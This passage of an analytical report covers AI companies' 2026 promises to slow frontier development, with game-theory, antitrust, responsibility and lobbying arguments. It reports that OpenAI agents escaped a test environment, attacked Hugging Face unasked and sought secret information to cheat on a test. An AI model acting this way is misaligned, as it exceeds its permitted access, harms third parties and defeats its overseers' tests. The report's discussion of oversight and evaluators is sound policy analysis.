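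If moral hazard had been at work, Anthropic should have become more careful once it expected less help, but it loosened its promise instead. The help it had hoped for would have bound its rivals too, so without it, restraint looked more likely to leave Anthropic behind them. Loosening a written promise does not prove that Anthropic took less care in practice. It said it would keep or improve its existing protections, and it began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

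#### What replaced the promise

An appendix to the new policy contains conditional commitments. Those that require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
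| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and some competitor is careless | No specific commitment |

The second row is what a company in an assurance game would promise. Carlsmith calls the restraint in the first row "burning a lead" and points out that it can last only as long as the lead does. The last row is the situation that worried Anthropic in February. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. This allows Anthropic to act alone but does not require it to.

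Anthropic also defines the conditions that trigger its promise. In July it specified that the research threshold would not count as crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. There may be good technical reasons for this, but a company that can redefine the conditions can delay when its promise applies.

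### Whether a lone pause achieves anything

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". They acknowledged that one company could pause immediately, but argued that this would mainly change who was in front and would not create the wider public discussion they thought was missing.

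OpenAI had taken a different position the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* quoted OpenAI's view that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it called for the pause, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing does not make the proposal insincere, but investors had little reason to object to it, because Anthropic would not have to pause until everyone else did.

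The argument against a lone pause is strongest when rivals are close behind, less careful and unlikely to react. But a company is a poor judge of whether its rivals are less careful. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observed that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they cannot all be right. In Carlsmith's example, a country that expects its competitor to rush has a safety reason to rush too only because its own AI is the safer of the two.

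Rivals may also react. In Gan's model of the race, they partly slowed down when one company did. Carlsmith gives further reasons for a company to drop out even if others continue. It may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, want to ease the pressure on everyone else, or want to act as it hopes others in its position would. A company that drops out could still publish safety research. But Carlsmith accepts that the remaining racers would be as dangerous as before.

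OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 that a leading developer can stop some work despite competition, without waiting for others. In July it disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI restarted a large paused training run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. This is weak evidence about longer pauses, because a short interruption is much easier for a developer to accept than a year's delay.

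### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list made that day included 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison later gave a total of 1,324.

The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists prominent signers from Google DeepMind but does not mention Pichai or Hassabis among them. It also cites Andrew Trask's rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

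The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They also did not pledge that their employers would slow down once the technology and rules existed, or name a danger that would call for slowing down.

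Mowshowitz argued that this vagueness had a purpose, because people who disagree about the size of the danger, or about whether it is time to slow down, can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording played down the threat. He called the phrase "may need" evasive, though he welcomed the admission that society might have to buy time.

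The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected harsher objections. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of the signers could not stop their companies, but Amodei and the chief scientists have considerable influence over theirs. Other critics suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

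The letter also showed that leaders within a company can disagree. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed it, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, attacked rival laboratories' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". If he sees little danger, he may be one of the leaders whom no assurance would persuade to slow down, and his refusal could keep other companies from having to honor a promise to slow down only if everyone does.

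### Three reasons for waiting

#### Verification

Anthropic says companies would need to confirm that rivals had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, but Favaro and Clark write that such inspection systems took decades to build.

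Monitoring can help even when it is far from perfect. Suppose a company that cheats has a 50% chance of being caught early enough for the other company to resume racing, and both then get 2. In the assurance game, a company now needs to be only 40% confident that the other will slow, down from 67%, before it slows too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer now averages 3.5 instead of 5, less than the 4 it would get by slowing too. Any chance of detection above one-third turns that prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

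Because it is hard to verify that a rival has stopped, a company has good reason not to stop indefinitely just because the rival promises to, but this does little to justify remaining hard to inspect itself. Anthropic already plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work. Without waiting for a treaty, it could let an outside inspector read them, and any developer could disclose its large training runs.

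#### Antitrust law

Competition law is an obstacle to a formal agreement in the United States. Felstead explains that the Sherman Act forbids competitors to conspire to restrain trade, and that courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever their purpose. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models could look like an agreement to limit output. In 1978 engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding endangered public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

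The features that would make a pause work would also help prove that it was an agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If the companies signed a contract to do this, its notices and penalties would be evidence against them. The scheme would be easier to defend if each company contracted separately with the same auditor, but it would still carry some risk.

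Antitrust law does not prevent a company from pausing alone. Felstead notes that Section 1 of the Act requires an agreement, and a unilateral pause involves none. A company could publish its own rule for stopping and follow it regardless of what others decide. It could also ask the competition authorities, which have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, to explain what they would allow. A company can therefore cite antitrust law to justify not signing a pact, but not to justify lacking a stopping rule of its own.

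#### China

The Next Web reported that the economist Christian Catalini responded to the letter by asking why China would hold back just because American laboratories did. Amodei, quoted by Willison, has a similar fear and warns about authoritarian governments building AI models "more powerful than those built by the US". On this view, American companies can safely slow down only as far as the American lead allows.

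That limits how much to slow down, but any lead leaves room for some delay. Suppose the leading American developer is eight months ahead of its Chinese competitors and one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If it delays its next model by two months, it falls behind that rival, but the United States is still seven months ahead of China. The pressure not to delay comes from competition at home, which American law could restrain without China's agreement.

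American developers would still use up their eight-month lead if they all delayed four successive models by two months each. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation or some way to keep the lead from shrinking. Companies can help preserve the lead on their own by protecting their models from theft. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Better protection against theft and distillation gives a careful company more time to spend on safety.

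### What a sincere promise would contain

A conditional commitment is easier to believe if it specifies what would trigger it, which other companies have to act, how anyone could check, and what the company would lose by backing out. Anthropic's essay makes part of this point when it says that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

| Promise or request | Trigger | Other parties | Way to check | Cost of backing out |
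|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional promises to delay | A model that crosses its research threshold, plus evidence about rivals | All competitors with such models, unnamed | Mostly Anthropic's own judgement | It must publish any change to the policy |
| Anthropic's statement of June 2026 | None yet | Developers "at or near the frontier", unnamed | Required, but not yet available | None stated |
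| The "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | None | A request for tools to be developed | None |

A stronger promise would not be hard to write. Google, for example, could promise not to start any training run above a stated size for 90 days if an outside tester found that any leading model could do most of the work of designing its successor. The promise would bind Google only if OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped too, and an independent auditor would confirm that all four had stopped. Google would also deposit money with a third party and lose it if it broke the promise.

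The deposit would only need to exceed what Google could gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gains 1 by racing while its rival slows, so a penalty worth more than 1 makes slowing the better choice. A company that already preferred to slow with the others would never expect to lose its deposit. It might still refuse because it distrusted the auditor or its lawyers feared an antitrust case, but it could then say which term it objected to and propose another.

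## Passing responsibility to governments

Some AI companies say the decision to slow down belongs to governments. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone — must ultimately determine the rules" for AI (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards*, 2026). A critic might call this displacement of responsibility, because OpenAI seems to treat its own conduct as something a government must answer for. A defender might reply that OpenAI is only describing the proper role of government.

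### Displacement, diffusion and many hands

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who think of themselves as decent can do harm without feeling guilty. One way, which he called displacement of responsibility, is to see their actions as carrying out an authority's orders and feel that the authority must answer for the results. The usual example is a soldier who says he was only following orders.

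Diffusion of responsibility occurs when many people take part in an action and each feels only slightly responsible for it. In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues had participants punish other people's mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks. Participants chose stronger shocks when the level depended on the choices of a group than when each decided alone.

No government has ordered OpenAI or Google to build superintelligence, so Bandura's idea of displacement fits them imperfectly. An AI executive who passes responsibility upwards is closer to saying that the government hasn't told them to stop than to saying, as a soldier might, that they were following orders.

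The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty in 1980, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that outsiders struggle to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued that individuals are still responsible for what they contribute, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He also rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing.

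Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which can mean that someone caused a harm, has a duty to fix it, or deserves blame for it. If a driver looking at his phone hits a pedestrian, paramedics have a duty to treat the injuries. The driver still caused the accident, deserves blame for it, and has duties of his own, such as staying at the scene.

| Meaning of "responsible" | A frontier developer | A government |
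|---|---|---|
| Caused the danger | By training the model | By subsidising the race or blocking safety rules |
| Has a duty to reduce it | By testing, securing or stopping its own models | By making rules that bind every developer |
| Deserves blame | If it knew of the danger and could have avoided it | If it had the warning and the power to act but did not |

Even if a government accepts the duty to regulate AI, developers still cause whatever danger their models create and may still deserve blame for it.

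### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers and of governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5. They rated the responsibility of members of the public affected by AI at only 2 or 3. For vulnerability, users and the affected public typically scored 4 or 5, and developers 3 or 4. Companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 for most risks, the lowest of any group.

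The experts rated both developers and governments as highly responsible, which was possible because they did not have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility. One wrote that governments and regulators have extreme responsibility, "even more than private companies". Another called developers primarily responsible because they decide how a model is designed.

These ratings do not establish who caused a danger or who deserves blame. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to help and contribution to the harm, so a high score might reflect any of these. Expertise in AI also doesn't make someone an authority on moral duties.

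Some people bear the risk while others are able to reduce it, and the study calls this a form of moral hazard. It is closer to an externality, since the experts did not say whether developers take less care because they expect others to step in.

The experts also estimated the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put it at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 12% if both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is still far higher than Pichai's optimism suggests.

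### The case for leaving the decision to governments

A slower pace of AI development would affect billions of people. It might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cancer treatment or weaken a country's defences. Nobody elected Altman or Amodei to weigh these outcomes against each other. Even if one of them chose wisely, people who disagreed could not vote him out, whereas voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it.

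OpenAI has applied this reasoning to decisions about military and intelligence uses of AI, saying that the role of companies is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". In another statement, it acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks, and said that democratically accountable standards should replace those rules.

Governments also have powers that companies lack. They can inspect a developer's data centres, fine the developer and negotiate with other countries. A voluntary pact binds only the companies that sign it, so a company whose leader thinks the danger is imaginary can stay out. On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to stop companies from training or releasing models, and wrote that only a legal requirement could make every company comply (*AI leaders beg*, Ya Libnan, 2026, reprinted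 from an Axios column).

Other dangerous industries already work this way. We expect a drug company to test its products honestly, but we don't let it decide which are safe enough to sell. If it asked for a strong regulator, few people would accuse it of shirking its responsibility.

OpenAI made its June statement while releasing a fairly specific plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It proposes a national framework based on state laws, a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the federal body that tests AI models), and a government-wide plan to withstand AI threats. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, noted that the blueprint would write recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law.

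The plan gave the government less power than OpenAI's statement implied. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint*, the federal body could assess models and recommend safeguards but could not block a release, so OpenAI would still have made the final decision about its own models. By the end of November, OpenAI went further and called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

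### How deferring can become evasion

These arguments support letting governments set a pace for everyone, but they do not imply that a company may go as fast as it likes until governments do so. Suppose Congress needs 18 months to pass a law and an agency needs another 12 to start enforcing it. A company that releases a new model every four months will release seven in the meantime, and will decide for itself how safe each one has to be.

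If a company has no legitimate right to impose a slower pace of AI development on the world, it is hard to see what gives it the right to impose a dangerously fast one. A company can slow its own work without deciding for anyone else, since its rivals remain free to continue. It also needs no one's permission to do so, whereas exposing people to a risk normally requires asking them first.

A company also risks little by asking for regulation that the government is unlikely to grant. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules for AI. A company could therefore ask for strict limits, expect a refusal and carry on as before. Its leaders might be sincere, but the request alone would not prove it.

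OpenAI has taken some responsibility itself, pausing some training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that slowing AI will take both government intervention and "collective action among frontier labs". That statement doesn't cover what OpenAI would do if neither its rivals nor the government acted.

### Each side points to the other

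In September 2026, companies and the US government each told the other to act. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Curi and colleagues described AI leaders as urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

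Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk supported it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and until March the White House's AI and crypto czar, replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own. He wrote that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability.

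Sacks repeated the argument to Bloomberg on 14 September. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he said that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not try to trade it for legal exemptions. He told CBS the same day that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

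Vice President JD Vance was suspicious too. He said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their request to a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did not say what he thought the companies hoped to gain. He accepted that AI carries risks and said Congress and the White House should agree on rules. Trump was more dismissive and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

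| Speaker | Who should act | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Governments and all developers together | One company cannot hold back its rivals |
| Bessent | Nobody in the United States, as long as China continues | Falling behind China would be worse |
| Sacks | Each company | Making a product safe is its maker's duty |
| Vance | Congress and the White House | AI has risks, but the companies' motives are suspect |

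Bandura's and Thompson's ideas both apply to this exchange. Each side could point to someone else with the power to act, and an outsider would struggle to say whose failure mattered most.

AI companies had asked the government to restrain them, but the government handed that task back to them through a "morally binding" commitment, which AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objected that the commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or punish violations.

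### Testing Sacks's challenge

Sacks is right that no law forces OpenAI or Anthropic to build a more capable model next year. A company acting alone can stop without an antitrust exemption. He is also right that a company shouldn't ask for something in return for meeting its duty to make its products safe.

His challenge also shows how little the companies had offered to give up. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an opinion article published on 16 September, noted that nobody had named an upcoming model that would be released later because of the new caution. A company that believed its own warning could have announced such a delay on its own.

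But a developer that is free to slow down may still be unable to slow the race. If OpenAI and Anthropic were three months ahead of every other developer and both stopped, the most advanced models would stay where they are for three months, and then another company would take the lead. Those months could be valuable, and if Sacks is right that the two companies form a duopoly, only they would need to hold back to gain them. A longer delay would require someone to restrain the companies behind them too.

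Sacks told the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but an agreement between competitors creates an antitrust risk. He refused the exemption that might have made such an agreement legally safe.

His preferred remedy, product liability, also has gaps. It makes a company pay after its product has caused harm, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and if humans went extinct, no court would be left to award damages. Product liability law also mainly covers things that companies sell, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Liability may still help with smaller harms. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 European law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless.

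Sacks's position is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's. If pausing would make the United States lose the AI race, voluntary pauses by its two leading companies could do so just as easily. Sacks himself opposed an industry-wide slowdown, so his invitation seems intended more to question the companies' sincerity than to reduce the danger.

He did accept a limited role for government. In the Bloomberg interview, he supported standards for transparency and auditing, as long as the auditors were truly independent. In doing so, he conceded that outsiders cannot take a company's word that its models are safe. If they can't, the duty to check falls partly on government.

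### Who should set the pace

Some critics agree that governments should act but object to companies designing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed Amodei's concern was genuine but wrote that it clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argued that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way.

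His main target was Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. These are outside experts from organisations such as the AI testing group METR who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to accepting them immediately.

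Karpf replied that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. This fits the evidence from German banks, where fines and intervention in management had some effect and warnings had none. He also pointed out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If the industry matches the salary, the evaluator depends on the industry's money. Karpf compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

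This is a good reason not to treat embedded evaluators as a substitute for regulation, but a weaker reason to reject them in the meantime, because an evaluator with limited independence may still notice things that nobody outside would. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to consider requiring embedded evaluators, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. His proposal meets Karpf's demand for legal force but doesn't address his complaint that the industry is shaping its own regulation. Sacks, who comes from the opposite political direction, shares that complaint and called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

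National governments have a problem of legitimacy too, since American voters would be choosing the pace of AI development for people in Kenya and Brazil. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly might decide more fairly, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

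### Whether companies build the institutions they count on

A company that sincerely wants governments to decide should help them become able to decide, or at least not hinder them. Its record on laws and elections is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, made this point in reply to the September warnings, writing that "there is a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and then paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Bores is not neutral, because donors from the AI industry had just helped to defeat him.

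#### State laws and federal preemption

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor and argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

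In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already met federal or European standards. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, has similar aims. Both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when the governor signed it in December 2025.

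Companies have also tried to stop states from making such laws. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support federal preemption of state AI rules, meaning that a national law would override them. That June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon wanted the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

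A single national rule can be better than fifty different state ones, so support for preempting state laws doesn't prove hostility to regulation. But it matters whether the national rule comes first, because a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them would have removed some of the few binding rules that developers faced.

OpenAI's position has changed since then. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps towards a common baseline. OpenAI also says it was the first American company to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, and among the first to make voluntary testing agreements with the American and British governments.

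#### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

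Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores when he ran for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a somewhat lower total of $21.3 million for that contest, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

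About three weeks before the primary, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, nevertheless described Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI, and said the group aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

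OpenAI cannot tell Brockman how to spend his own fortune, so the distinction between him and the company is real. But he helps run OpenAI and profits if regulation stays light. He also signed *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's November essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He could consistently want strict national limits and no state ones. It is harder to reconcile those limits with funding a network that campaigns for light regulation and attacked one of the few legislators to have passed a safety law.

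OpenAI also said that political groups should be honest about whom they represent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections. Such a gift can still support campaigns indirectly, because covering a group's other costs can free money for them. Amodei also personally gave Public First $1 million. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025, with tens of millions of dollars to support state candidates who favour the industry.

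| Company | State safety bills | Federal preemption | Money in the midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously backed SB 1047 once amended; endorsed SB 53 | Opposed the ten-year ban | Millions to a non-profit linked to Public First; $1 million from Amodei |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; sought an easier way to comply with SB 53; later praised the state laws | Asked for it in 2025; proposed a national law based on state laws in 2026 | None from the company; large personal gifts from its president to Leading the Future |
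| Google | Objected to SB 1047 | Asked for it in 2025 | Not among the donors named by Stan or Sledge |
| Meta | Objected to SB 1047 | Lobbied for the ten-year ban | Tens of millions for its own super PACs |

Anthropic has the best record on this test, although its critics would say that it supports the rules it finds easiest to follow. Karpf noted that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does. Such a requirement would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals, but it could still protect the public.

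Google's record matters most for Pichai's argument, because he counts on a response from society and has called for good regulation. Google could say that it objected to SB 1047 because the bill was badly designed, and that it wanted preemption because a national law would be better. Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026. If Google had won preemption without a national law, it would have weakened the response from society that its chief executive was relying on.

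## What happened when the alarm was raised in 2026

Pichai predicted that people would act together once they saw that AI was very dangerous. Events in the second half of 2026 tested part of that prediction. In July OpenAI lost control of some of its own AI systems. Alarm spread within weeks, and by mid-September leaders of the four biggest laboratories agreed that development should slow down. By early December, though, Congress had passed no law to limit frontier AI, and no government had required the delays that cost companies the most.

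### From an accident to a public alarm

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a closed test environment and were attacking Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that thousands of agents had found a way out and that hundreds had joined the attack. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (ABC News, 2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that its system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had looked for secret information to help it cheat.

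OpenAI stopped the attack and paused training for two weeks from late July, but did not restart one large run until 28 August. In early August the US government set up a voluntary pre-release security review of advanced models. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* noted in mid-September that the terms of this review were still unclear.

OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), warned in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He recalled a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Even then, they had wondered how to alert people. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, understood Pachocki to mean that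 OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that other companies and countries would have to accept enforceable safety standards too.

On the day Pachocki's essay warned about AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company was counting 3.1 workdays of research by AI agents for every human workday.

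Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly supported him. Curi and colleagues quoted Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

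Joe Benton, who had also left an Anthropic safety team, wrote three days later that many safety researchers felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Over the previous few months, he had become more worried about AI's ability to help build its successors. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

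His plan had three parts:

- Frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators and give them desks, access badges and company laptops.
- Democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of development, possibly with waivers from antitrust law.
- The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz followed the responses through the day. Musk, who had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and also committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

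The agreement on pacing was narrower than it seemed. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quoted him as saying that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring a system and proving it safe have significant costs. By that definition, a company is pacing itself whenever its safety work slows it down at all.

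Other technology leaders rejected a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that each laboratory already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe speed. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down. He said that "we don't need any new laws" because market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to letting a handful of companies control it.

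The companies' reputation was another obstacle. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that most people agreed the industry needed oversight, but few trusted the industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it.

### Washington's response

Some members of Congress responded at once. Berkowitz reported that legislators were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to stay in session and do something about AI. President Trump, who had dismissed the call for regulation, argued that stricter safety rules could give China an advantage. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* contrasted his position with that of Barack Obama and Kamala Harris, who both wanted public oversight.

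The administration responded mainly with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" commitment that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks, who had challenged the companies to slow down by themselves, said they were "accepting responsibility", but Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

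The Accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Doing so could matter a great deal, because the companies have already publicly accepted outside audits in principle. Until the Accord is legally binding, a signatory that dismissed its auditors would risk only embarrassment.

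#### China

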